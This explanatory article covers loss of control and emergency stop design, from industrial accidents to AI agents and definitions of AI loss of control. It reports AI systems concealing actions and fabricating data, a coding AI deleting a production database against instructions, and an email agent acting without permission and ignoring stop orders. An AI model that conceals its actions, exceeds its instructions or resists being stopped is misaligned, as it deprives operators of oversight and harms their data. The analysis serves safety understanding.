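# Losing control of an autonomous system, and the emergency shutdown

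## What does it mean to lose control of a system, and what is a kill switch?

Loss of control means that the people who run a system cannot direct, correct or stop it when it matters. Engineers use the phrase about aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors, and legislators and researchers now use it about artificial intelligence too. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of AI agents it was testing.

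A kill switch, or emergency stop, is a mechanism that halts a system quickly when the normal way of stopping it is too slow or has failed. The red button on an escalator is an example. Nuclear engineers call the emergency shutdown of a reactor a scram. Safety officers at rocket ranges can blow up a vehicle that strays off course, as they did in 1986 with the boosters that flew on after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. Designers accept damage to the equipment because injuries to people are worse.

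Interest in automatic stops grew as crews shrank. A steam locomotive carried a driver and a fireman, and if the driver collapsed, the fireman could almost always stop the train. Electric trams and underground trains had only one person in the cab. Some AI systems now work for hours with nobody following each step.

### Operators, autonomous systems and AI agents

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and is responsible for what it does. The operator of an escalator in a shopping centre, for example, is the company that manages the centre.

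An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out several steps without anyone approving each one. For example, the owner of a robot lawn mower sets its boundary and hours, and the mower plans its own path. An escalator is not autonomous because it has only one thing to do.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. An agent asked for a cheap flight can open the airline's site, fill in the form and pay, while a chatbot only returns text. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, ordinary users can easily get agents that control a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private files and email.

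The model inside an agent only proposes actions. The harness, which is ordinary software, runs the model and carries out its proposals. For example, if the model proposes an email to a landlord, the harness sends it. An operator can therefore stop an agent in at least two places, the model and the harness, and the harness can block the next action whatever the model proposes.

The mower can also illustrate loss of control. Suppose it rolls towards the road and keeps rolling after its owner presses "stop" on a phone. Even if it stops after crossing the road, the owner has lost control, because the stop came too late. A mower that merely misses a strip of grass has gone wrong, but its owner can still correct it.

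### Three ways to be without a stop

Sometimes the operator does not know that anything is wrong. The mower leaves the garden while its owner is at work, so the owner does not stop it, even though all its buttons work. An AI system can also mislead its operator. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, collects cases in which AI systems concealed their actions or made up data, giving the operator a false picture of events.

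In other cases the operator knows something is wrong but has no working way to stop the system. Many motorboats have a cord that runs from the engine switch to the driver's life jacket, so that the engine cuts out if the driver falls overboard. Some drivers attach the cord to the boat instead for convenience. If they then fall overboard, they know the boat is still running but can't stop it. Such accidents have killed some people and caused others to lose limbs.

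An operator may also have the means to stop a system and not use it. For example, the manager of the shopping centre might hear the escalator grinding on the busiest Saturday of the year and let it run until closing time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes the possibility that people come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they cannot collectively decide to switch them off. It is debatable whether such cases count as "loss of control", since each button still works, but an engineer who would be fired for pressing it without a manager's approval may not feel in control.

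These distinctions are less clear in real cases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in working AI products as "glitches". An operator who does that has seen the evidence without recognising the loss of control.

### The five steps of a stop

Suppose a child's shoe catches in the comb of an escalator, the toothed plate where the steps slide under the floor. Five things have to happen.

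1. Noticing. Someone sees the shoe or hears the child. The evidence or measurement that should set off a stop is its trigger.
2. Deciding. That person judges that the situation is bad enough and that they may act. The recognised right to order a shutdown is called stop authority. On an escalator every passer-by has it, which is unusual.
3. Sending the order. The person reaches the red button and presses it. With a distant system the order has to travel over a network, and it may need a shutdown code, a secret or digital signature which proves that the sender is entitled to give it.
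4. The order taking effect. The motor loses power and the steps come to rest. Until they do, the shoe keeps moving.
5. Staying stopped. The escalator stands still until a member of staff restarts it with a key. It has then reached a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and it remains there.

A failure at any one step can prevent the stop. An operator who does not know about the problem has failed at noticing, and the manager on the busy Saturday failed at deciding. The boat driver, in the water, decided at once but could not send the order.

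The steps also take time, and their total must be shorter than the time the harm takes to happen. A single figure may cover only one step. For example, American law requires the blades of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the controls. That limit covers the time the order takes to work, but not the time the user takes to see a foot near the blade.

Gruetzemacher divides the handling of an AI incident in a similar way, into detection, verification, response and recovery, following the usual practice for computer security incidents. Verification, the check that the alarm is real, comes between noticing and deciding. It takes no time on an escalator but may take most of the time available with an AI system. The response consists of containment, which halts the incident, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment.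 Gruetzemacher argues that skipping neutralisation brings back the original problem, much as restarting the escalator with the shoe still in the comb would. This is harder with software than with machinery, because a program can have copies, and halting one doesn't stop the others.

### What an emergency stop is not

A normal shutdown turns off the parts of a system in order, so that nothing breaks. An emergency stop gives up that order for speed. For example, holding down the power button of a frozen computer turns it off quickly but can lose unsaved work. An emergency stop also has to be usable by a frightened person with no training. Engineering standards for machinery cover emergency stops in detail.

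A paused system keeps its place in the task, its settings and usually its permissions, and one command resumes its work. This is convenient for an operator who wants to investigate something odd, but a pause is a weak way to stop a system if that system or another program can give the command to resume.

An emergency stop needs a person to recognise the danger and act. A dead man's switch removes that need for one danger, the absence of the operator. The machine runs only while somebody holds a handle or presses a pedal, so it stops even if that person faints.

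A simple pedal can fail because an incapacitated driver's weight may hold it down. In 2003, on a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, the driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Modern trains add a buzzer that sounds every minute or so, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't respond. Spacecraft use a related device, a timer that resets with every valid command from the ground. If it runs out, the craft starts looking for another way to receive commands and may enter a protective mode. Similarly, an AI agent can run in a harness that halts it unless a person renews its permission.

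Withdrawing a product is slower than using a kill switch, and it ends the supply of the product rather than stopping a machine that is already running. A company that withdraws a saw from sale does nothing to the saws already in workshops. When a company runs an AI model on its own computers, withdrawing the model can come close to shutting it down, because customers lose access. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't control the copies.

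Phone makers also commonly use the term "kill switch" for a feature that lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely. California has required this feature since 2015.

### How official and research bodies define loss of control of AI

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician I. J. Good all raised the worry of losing control of machines in the early decades of computing, but there is still no shared definition of "loss of control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the literature on AI and then in older industries, and found none in either. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. In car safety, it means that a car skids away from the driver's intended path. Nuclear regulators use it for both a runaway chain reaction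 and a mislaid radioactive source.

Definitions of loss of control over AI differ most on whether they include cases where someone can regain control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps makers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...", and does not require the loss to last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".

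Stix and colleagues apply the two approaches to a real case. A coding AI wiped a company's entire production database, the live data its business ran on, despite instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European code because nobody could reliably direct the system, but not under the safety report, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 edition and found it unclear whether a very expensive recovery would qualify under its phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 wording makes clear that it would, but the *Singapore Consensus 2026* keeps the older, ambiguous phrase.

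The Institute for Security and Technology's definition falls somewhere between the two. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a hypothetical state in which an AI system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. Under that definition, whether the wiped database counts as a loss of control seems to depend on whether the company had a backup.

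They add a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research; at level 3, several incidents in working products show a consistent pattern; at level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed. Verma, in the institute's interview with the authors, places the important line between levels 3 and 4, where the ability to reverse course may start to break down. Past that line, operators cannot return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. The authors decline to say which level applies today. Their report states that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, while Tkeshelashvili in the interview calls the erosion of human oversight "already happening". These statements are consistent only if the erosion is a warning sign of losing control rather than the loss itself.

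A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly than any of these. It lists several conditions, any one of which is enough, and one is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a narrower definition, which requires both that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and that unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow.

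The definitions also differ over who has to lose control. For Tkeshelashvili and colleagues it is the operator, and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it is everyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the developer's failure to "reliably predict or steer" the system. If a customer cannot halt an agent but the company that hosts the model can, the customer has lost control, but not everyone has. A system that anyone could switch off at any moment would still meet Uuk and colleagues' definition if it kept surprising its developers.

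Their emphasis on prediction comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four kinds of control. A system can follow orders to the letter, interpret them with common sense, work out what the person probably wants, or act on what it believes people would approve without waiting for an order. Literal obedience is dangerous and sometimes impossible, as with the order "disobey me". Each step away from literal obedience avoids some accidents but makes the system harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues limit the term "loss of control" to failures of the two middle kinds, and for their review of the evidence they narrow it further, to systems that seek power and resist correction. After grading 19 studies on models available up to mid-2025, they call loss of control in this sense "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to rate the quality of the evidence and warn against reading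 it as a probability.

Control can also be lost when an operator could stop a system but does not. Researchers call loss of control passive when people hand over so many decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful, and active when the system itself undermines oversight. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and some of the passive kind elsewhere, as a risk to human autonomy. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply accident-analysis methods from safety engineering to the problem. They note that concerns range from present-day risks to a gradual loss of human power.

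Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three grades instead of arguing over where it begins. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database seems to belong here. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. They set its lower limit at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The grades depend on how bad the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and the second measure is the more relevant to shutdown. However, they had no separate data for it. They used the same estimate of economic cost to place each of their 12 scenarios on both measures, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is expensive but easy to stop.

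## How does an emergency stop work, and when is stopping itself dangerous?

The design of a system's emergency stop largely determines how hard the system is to interrupt when it is causing harm. Machine builders have had rules for designing these stops for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the main ones in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). The standard covers all machines except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

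### What the button has to do

A single human action, such as pressing a button or pulling the cord beside a conveyor, must start the emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and take priority over whatever else the machine is doing, so a packing machine halfway through a cleaning cycle can't finish the cycle first. But the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as ISO's examples of releasing trapped people and suppressing fires.

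After someone presses the emergency stop button, no start command may have any effect until a person deliberately resets the button. The reset itself must not start the machine, so the rollers stay still if a worker twists the button back out while a colleague still has an arm in them.

ISO also requires that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the emergency stop. A worker who wonders whether the stop will drop a load on someone will hesitate, so the designer has to deal with such effects in advance. On some grinding machines, for example, an electromagnet holds the steel part in place. The stop has to leave the magnet on, because cutting all the power would release the part while the grinding wheel was still spinning, and the wheel could throw it across the workshop.

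For the same reason, a button should sometimes stop only part of a production line. ISO normally requires each button to stop the whole machine, but it allows exceptions where doing so could create new hazards. In a bakery, stopping the belt that carries bread through the oven could start a fire, so the button beside the slicer might stop only the slicer.

An emergency stop may not replace guards and other safety measures, since a hand may be in the blades before anyone reaches the button.

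### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once. It suits the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout, which is slow and light and stops almost immediately. It is a poor choice for heavy machinery that keeps moving without power. In its product documentation (*Definitions BDDA250D*), Schneider Electric warns users to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop.

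A category 1 stop slows the machine down under power and then cuts the power. This suits an industrial centrifuge, because its drum might spin for minutes after a power cut, while its motor can stop it much sooner. Robot arms often stop this way too. In one robot controller's manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second. The disadvantage is that the motors and their controller must still be working during that second.

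Category 2 is more like a pause, since it stops the machine but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes an arm that stays on its planned path as it stops and keeps its motors powered. This suits a robot holding a windscreen above a car body while the next car moves into place, because the motors hold the glass still. However, a machine with power can also move again if it receives a wrong command. *Stop Category*, by the German sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 in an emergency, and ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

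### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe emergency stop halts the machine when power or signal is lost, so that a broken wire doesn't leave the stop button useless. The machine runs only while a small current flows through the button. Pressing the button interrupts the current, and so does a broken wire. Lift brakes use the same principle. An electric current holds the brake open against springs, so in a power cut the springs close it and stop the lift.

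Some stops are unnecessary, because every loose connection halts the machine. Operators who lose production to these stops may be tempted to disable the emergency stop.

Fail-safe design also needs a state that is safe without power, and some systems don't have one. A scrapyard crane that lifts cars with an electromagnet drops the car if the power fails. An airliner has no such state until it lands. A program that runs on many computers at once has no single power supply to cut.

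### A separate safety controller

Refineries and chemical plants need stops that work without anyone pressing a button. Suppose a pump is filling a tank with petrol. The ordinary control computer reads the level and adjusts the pump. A safety controller is a second computer with its own level sensor and valve, used only to close that valve when the tank is too full. The standard IEC 61511 covers such systems and requires them to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a problem there doesn't disable the safety functions.

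An emergency stop needs to be separate from the ordinary controls because those controls may be the cause of the problem. If a tank's gauge sticks at half full, the control computer keeps pumping, and a stop that relied on the same gauge would never act. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was being filled at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The tank had a separate high-level switch, but it did not work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

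### How reliable is a stop that nobody tests?

A fault that triggers an emergency stop unnecessarily is obvious, but one that prevents the stop from working may show no sign until a test or a real emergency, because the stop is idle nearly all the time. Engineers call the second kind a dangerous undetected failure.

A simple formula estimates how often a stop will fail when somebody needs it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

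The chance that the stop has failed is zero just after a successful test, then grows steadily to roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. An emergency can come at any point in that time, so the average chance that the stop has failed when it is needed is half of that.

Suppose an emergency stop has 0.000001 dangerous undetected failures an hour, or about one every 114 years. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044, which is about one emergency in 230. If it is tested every ten years, the probability is about 0.044, or one in 23. IEC 61511 grades safety functions partly by this probability, and the longer interval alone moves the stop down one grade.

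If nobody ever tests the stop, the test interval is its entire age. After 20 years, the chance that this stop no longer works is about 16% and rising. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the stop worked when it was installed, which nobody has checked.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault and that someone then repairs it. It covers parts that break at random but not design mistakes, which can make a stop harmful even when every part works as intended.

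### Chernobyl: a shutdown that could add power

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, according to a chronology in the trade journal NEI Magazine, alarms showed that power was rising too fast. Explosions then destroyed the reactor.

The button sent control rods down into the reactor's core. The rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so lowering them should reduce the power. But most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. That night almost all the rods were fully raised. In that position, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As a rod started down, its graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction in the bottom of the core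 sped up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first found their account plausible, but in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) its advisory group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The group concluded that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor", though it could not be certain. Another explanation is that the cooling pumps were slowing down, which let more water boil, and in this type of reactor extra steam could increase the power. The group thought it hardly mattered which of the two came last, because the rods could have caused the accident in either case.

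The group also changed its mind about an automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked before the accident. In 1986 it wrote that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor a little earlier by inserting the same rods.

Engineers had known of the flaw for more than two years. They measured it in late 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to a Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted, at Chernobyl's unit 4. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes but did not make them. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

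The reactor also lacked the separation between control and shutdown that IEC 61511 now requires in other industries. Operators used the same system of rods to adjust the power from hour to hour and to shut the reactor down. When they raised rods to keep the power up, they also weakened the shutdown. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core, but the equipment that calculated this figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The operators thought the limit was meant to help them spread the power evenly, and did not know how much it mattered for safety.

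After the accident, Soviet engineers told the IAEA that they had redesigned the rods to remove the water below them and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They had also added a fast system of 24 extra rods, meant to take effect in under 2.5 seconds.

### Lac-Mégantic: a stop that did not last

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and went to a hotel. About two hours later the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour, derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic and caught fire, killing 47 people.

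Hand brakes on seven vehicles and air brakes on the locomotives had held the train on the slope. Hand brakes are mechanical and need no power, but the air brakes needed compressed air from a running engine. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) calculated in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay where it was. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the air brakes another 215,500.

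Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and the engineer had to test that they did. As the TSB's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* explains, he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak. The train needed at least 17 or 18 hand brakes, and perhaps as many as 26, but the company's minimum was nine.

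Soon after he left, the one engine still running caught fire. Firefighters shut it down with its emergency fuel cut-off, as railway instructions told them to, and the fire went out. The emergency stop worked, but it also cut off the air supply to the brakes. Air pressure in the brakes then fell by about one pound per square inch a minute. After an hour the total braking force had dropped to 146,000 pounds, slightly less than was needed to hold the train.

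The train also had a fail-safe brake. An air pipe runs along the whole train, and when the pressure in it falls, each car applies its own brakes with air from its own tank, so a burst hose stops the train. But to prevent false stops, the valves react only when the pressure falls by about 3 psi per minute or more, and this leak was too slow. According to the TSB, these brakes would probably have held the train until morning if they had come on.

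The locomotive's electronic safety control, a successor to the dead man's pedal, might also have applied the brakes. Such controls usually do so when they lose power, but somebody had wired this one straight to the battery, so it stayed on when the firefighters switched off the electricity. The TSB tested eight of the company's locomotives, and on five, cutting the power did not apply the brakes. Workshop inspections did not check for this because no rule required the function. The TSB's laboratory examined three locomotives and found no documents for the changes to their electrical systems.

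The engineer had secured trains at Nantes with similar numbers of hand brakes on many nights, and none had rolled away. But crews had always left an engine running, so those nights did not show that the hand brakes alone could hold a train.

Canada has since tightened its rules for parked trains. Uncontrolled movements of railway equipment, including minor ones in rail yards, peaked at 78 in 2019 and fell to 33 in 2023. In 2016, part of the new protection, a system meant to stop a locomotive from rolling away, failed and a train crept about 80 feet. Tests then found the same defect in other locomotives of that series. Transport Canada, the government department responsible, considers the problem dealt with. But in March 2026 the TSB still rated the response only "Satisfactory in Part", because some main lines are not protected by a derail, a device that forces runaway equipment off the rails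 before it reaches the main line.

### Triton: an attack on the stop itself

In 2017, attackers placed malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, alleging that he and others designed the software to keep the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally.

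Instead, the software caused a fault, and the controllers' fail-safe design protected the plant by shutting it down twice. Engineers blamed the first shutdown, in June, on an equipment failure and discovered the attack only after the second, in August.

If the attackers had succeeded, they would have deliberately created a dangerous undetected failure. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't apply to sabotage. An attacker can disable a stop the day after its yearly test, and can disable the backup too if it is a controller of the same type. Plants often also have a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high and has no software to attack.

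### What the designer has to specify

The designer has to decide in advance what the consequences of a stop will be, because the person at the button should not have to think about them. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and deleting each old copy as it goes.

The designer first has to define the safe state, which usually involves more than being switched off. For this agent, it could mean that every record exists complete in at least one database and that the agent can't change either database. For a nuclear reactor, it includes cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then knocked out the cooling, and all three cores melted. The EU's AI Act mentions a "stop" button for high-risk AI systems and also refers to a halt in a safe state.

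The order of the steps also matters, because a stop that cuts the agent off while it is writing a record may damage that record. The harness could first block any new action, then finish or undo the current one, and finally withdraw the agent's access, much like a category 1 stop. The middle step needs a time limit, after which the harness withdraws access even if the step is incomplete. Otherwise a faulty agent could keep doing damage for as long as that step took.

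Once the system is in a safe state, something has to keep it there, and that mechanism should need no power or attention. At Nantes, most of the braking force came from air that was leaking away. For the agent, only a person should be able to restore its access. Many companies use software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and this software must not restart the agent.

Finally, the stop needs a test schedule, a clear definition of a pass, and someone to check that it is back in service after each test. The test has to reproduce the difficult conditions. Testing a train's hand brakes means releasing the air brakes first, and testing the agent's stop means stopping the agent in the middle of a record, using copies of the data.

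Tests can also be dangerous, so a test plan has to state when to abandon the test. The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of a backup power supply for the pumps. The plant should have completed this test before unit 4 went into service in December 1983. When the reactor could not reach the planned power level, the staff changed the test on the spot and carried on.

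## How do operators lose control of systems they built?

An operator can lose control of a system even when its emergency stop works. In November 2014, workers at a chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, took seven hours to stop a leak of poisonous gas by closing a valve. The valve worked when they used it, but for most of that time nobody realised they needed to close it.

### DuPont La Porte: 32 alarms before the leak

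DuPont used methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage, to make an insecticide at its La Porte plant. About 24,000 pounds of it escaped, and four workers died. *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

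The insecticide unit had shut down earlier that week. Water got into a pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, and in the cold the two formed an ice-like plug. Operators ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. They also opened valves into a waste gas pipe to give the warming chemical room to expand. They did not realize that liquid could flow through the same pipe into the production building.

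This work caused small leaks, which set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Staff attributed the alarms to the repair. They were also used to smelling methyl mercaptan every day without feeling ill, because people can detect it at two parts per billion, far below the level that harms them. The alarms went off only at 25 parts per million, more than 10,000 times that concentration and above the federal workplace limit of 10 parts per million.

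By about 2:50 a.m. on 15 November the plug had melted, and the control panel showed high pressure. Water often collected in the waste gas pipe, and staff usually dealt with it by draining the pipe by hand. The shift supervisor and an operator each went to the building, probably to drain it. One of them, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves soon after 3 a.m., and methyl mercaptan came out. Three gas detectors in the building went off at about 3:25. The operator at the control panel, who was still trying to bring the pressure down, acknowledged the alarms but did not remember them afterwards. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital also acted on a wrong diagnosis while their software kept placing unwanted orders.

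At about 3:30 the operator in the building called for help by radio. Three colleagues ran in without breathing equipment. They did not know about the gas, and the building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn them. A fourth followed with small escape respirators. Two of those four died, as did the supervisor and the operator who had called.

The detectors worked, but people did not notice the danger. After 32 alarms for minor leaks, three more did not seem like a reason to act. Those three alarms probably came too late to save the supervisor, but anyone who had understood them could have told the rescuers to put on breathing equipment first.

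Staff next failed to decide what to do. Data in the control room showed methyl mercaptan flowing out of its storage tank, but nobody looked at it for hours. The supervisor was responsible for finding the source of a leak, but he was dead, and nobody else on the night shift was designated to replace him. The operator at the control panel could have found the source, but the emergency team had him draw floor plans of the building, which took about an hour and a half. Staff turned off the tank's pump at 6:02 and closed its emergency valve at 10:07.

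### Boeing 737 MAX: four seconds or ten

The workers at La Porte had been trained on methyl mercaptan, but most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know that their aircraft contained the software that would later cause two crashes.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the plane's heavier engines, mounted in a new position, could raise the nose too far in certain conditions. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

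The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface. They already had a procedure for using these switches if the motor ran out of control. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and relied on crews to recognise its effects as this familiar fault.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes for the US Congress, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and had called the condition "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing reports noted the result, according to CBS News, but the company never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

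The assumption affected how much scrutiny MCAS received. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the four-second figure helped to place an MCAS failure in the less severe "major" category. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail further and act in more flight conditions without repeating its safety assessments. One test pilot's result in a simulator can't establish how long an average crew needs, but a test pilot would presumably do better than most, so Boeing had good reason to test more crews.

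The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at once. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately, as Aerospace America reported. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond in a certain way, but did not clearly explain how to account for many simultaneous alerts.

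The Lion Air crew never identified what was moving the tail. Before the second crash, Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines instructions. The Ethiopian crew used the switches to cut the power within a minute of the first nose-down command. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft in an unsafe state, because the tail surface stayed where MCAS had moved it and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the crew to move it back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

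### An AI agent that went on deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent on her own computer. OpenClaw is open-source software that people can connect to their email and other accounts and instruct by chat.

Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without asking. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut down all its processes by hand. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the posts in which she described what happened.

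Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent while it was still deleting. She sent her orders through the chat, but they had no effect, so the fourth step failed. Shutting down the processes worked because it stopped the harness.

Yue thinks her inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, which erased her instruction to wait. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the harness condenses the earlier part, and details can disappear. Her routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that didn't show it would work on a large one, just as the nights when the train at Nantes stayed put with an engine running didn't show it would stay put with the engine off.

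Compaction may explain why the agent began deleting, but it doesn't explain well why it continued, since the orders to stop were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop", and she had phrased her orders differently. If the users are right, the model may have processed her orders as ordinary conversation. A stop command that requires exact wording is poorly designed for someone in a panic.

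When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it said it did and that it had broken the rule. This answer conflicts with her explanation but doesn't disprove it, because her question had just repeated the rule, and a model can write a convincing apology without any record of why it acted.

### How often does anything stop a harmful AI system?

Three cases are too few to show which failures are common. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Perez used 1,400 records of incidents between 2003 and 2026. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every record. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

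He defines a stop as anything that interrupted the use of the system, from an automatic cut-off to a court order, but not an apology, a later software update or a lawsuit. This is much broader than an "emergency stop", yet nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%.

Companies and other private organisations decided on 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Only 32 stops, or 13%, came from a technical mechanism built into the system.

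Built-in stops may work more often than that last figure suggests, because when a robot's emergency stop halts it before it touches anyone, there is usually nothing to report. The database accepts near misses but does not label them, so nobody knows how many it contains. The 80% has the same weakness, since it is a share of publicly reported failures rather than of all dangerous moments involving AI.

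Perez also seems inconsistent in how he separates a stop from a late reaction. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. Yet he counts both the grounding of the 737 MAX and Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, although Uber's car had already killed a pedestrian.

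### What was missing when nothing stopped the system?

The models also classified incidents by whether a stop would have been feasible, and rated none as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez describes a simple failure of this kind outside AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later.

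In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Perez recorded that legal authority was missing in 506 of them. The system could be stopped, but nobody had the power to require it. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

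In the remaining 126, the necessary technology was missing. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Stopping the car would have required a hazard detector that did not yet exist.

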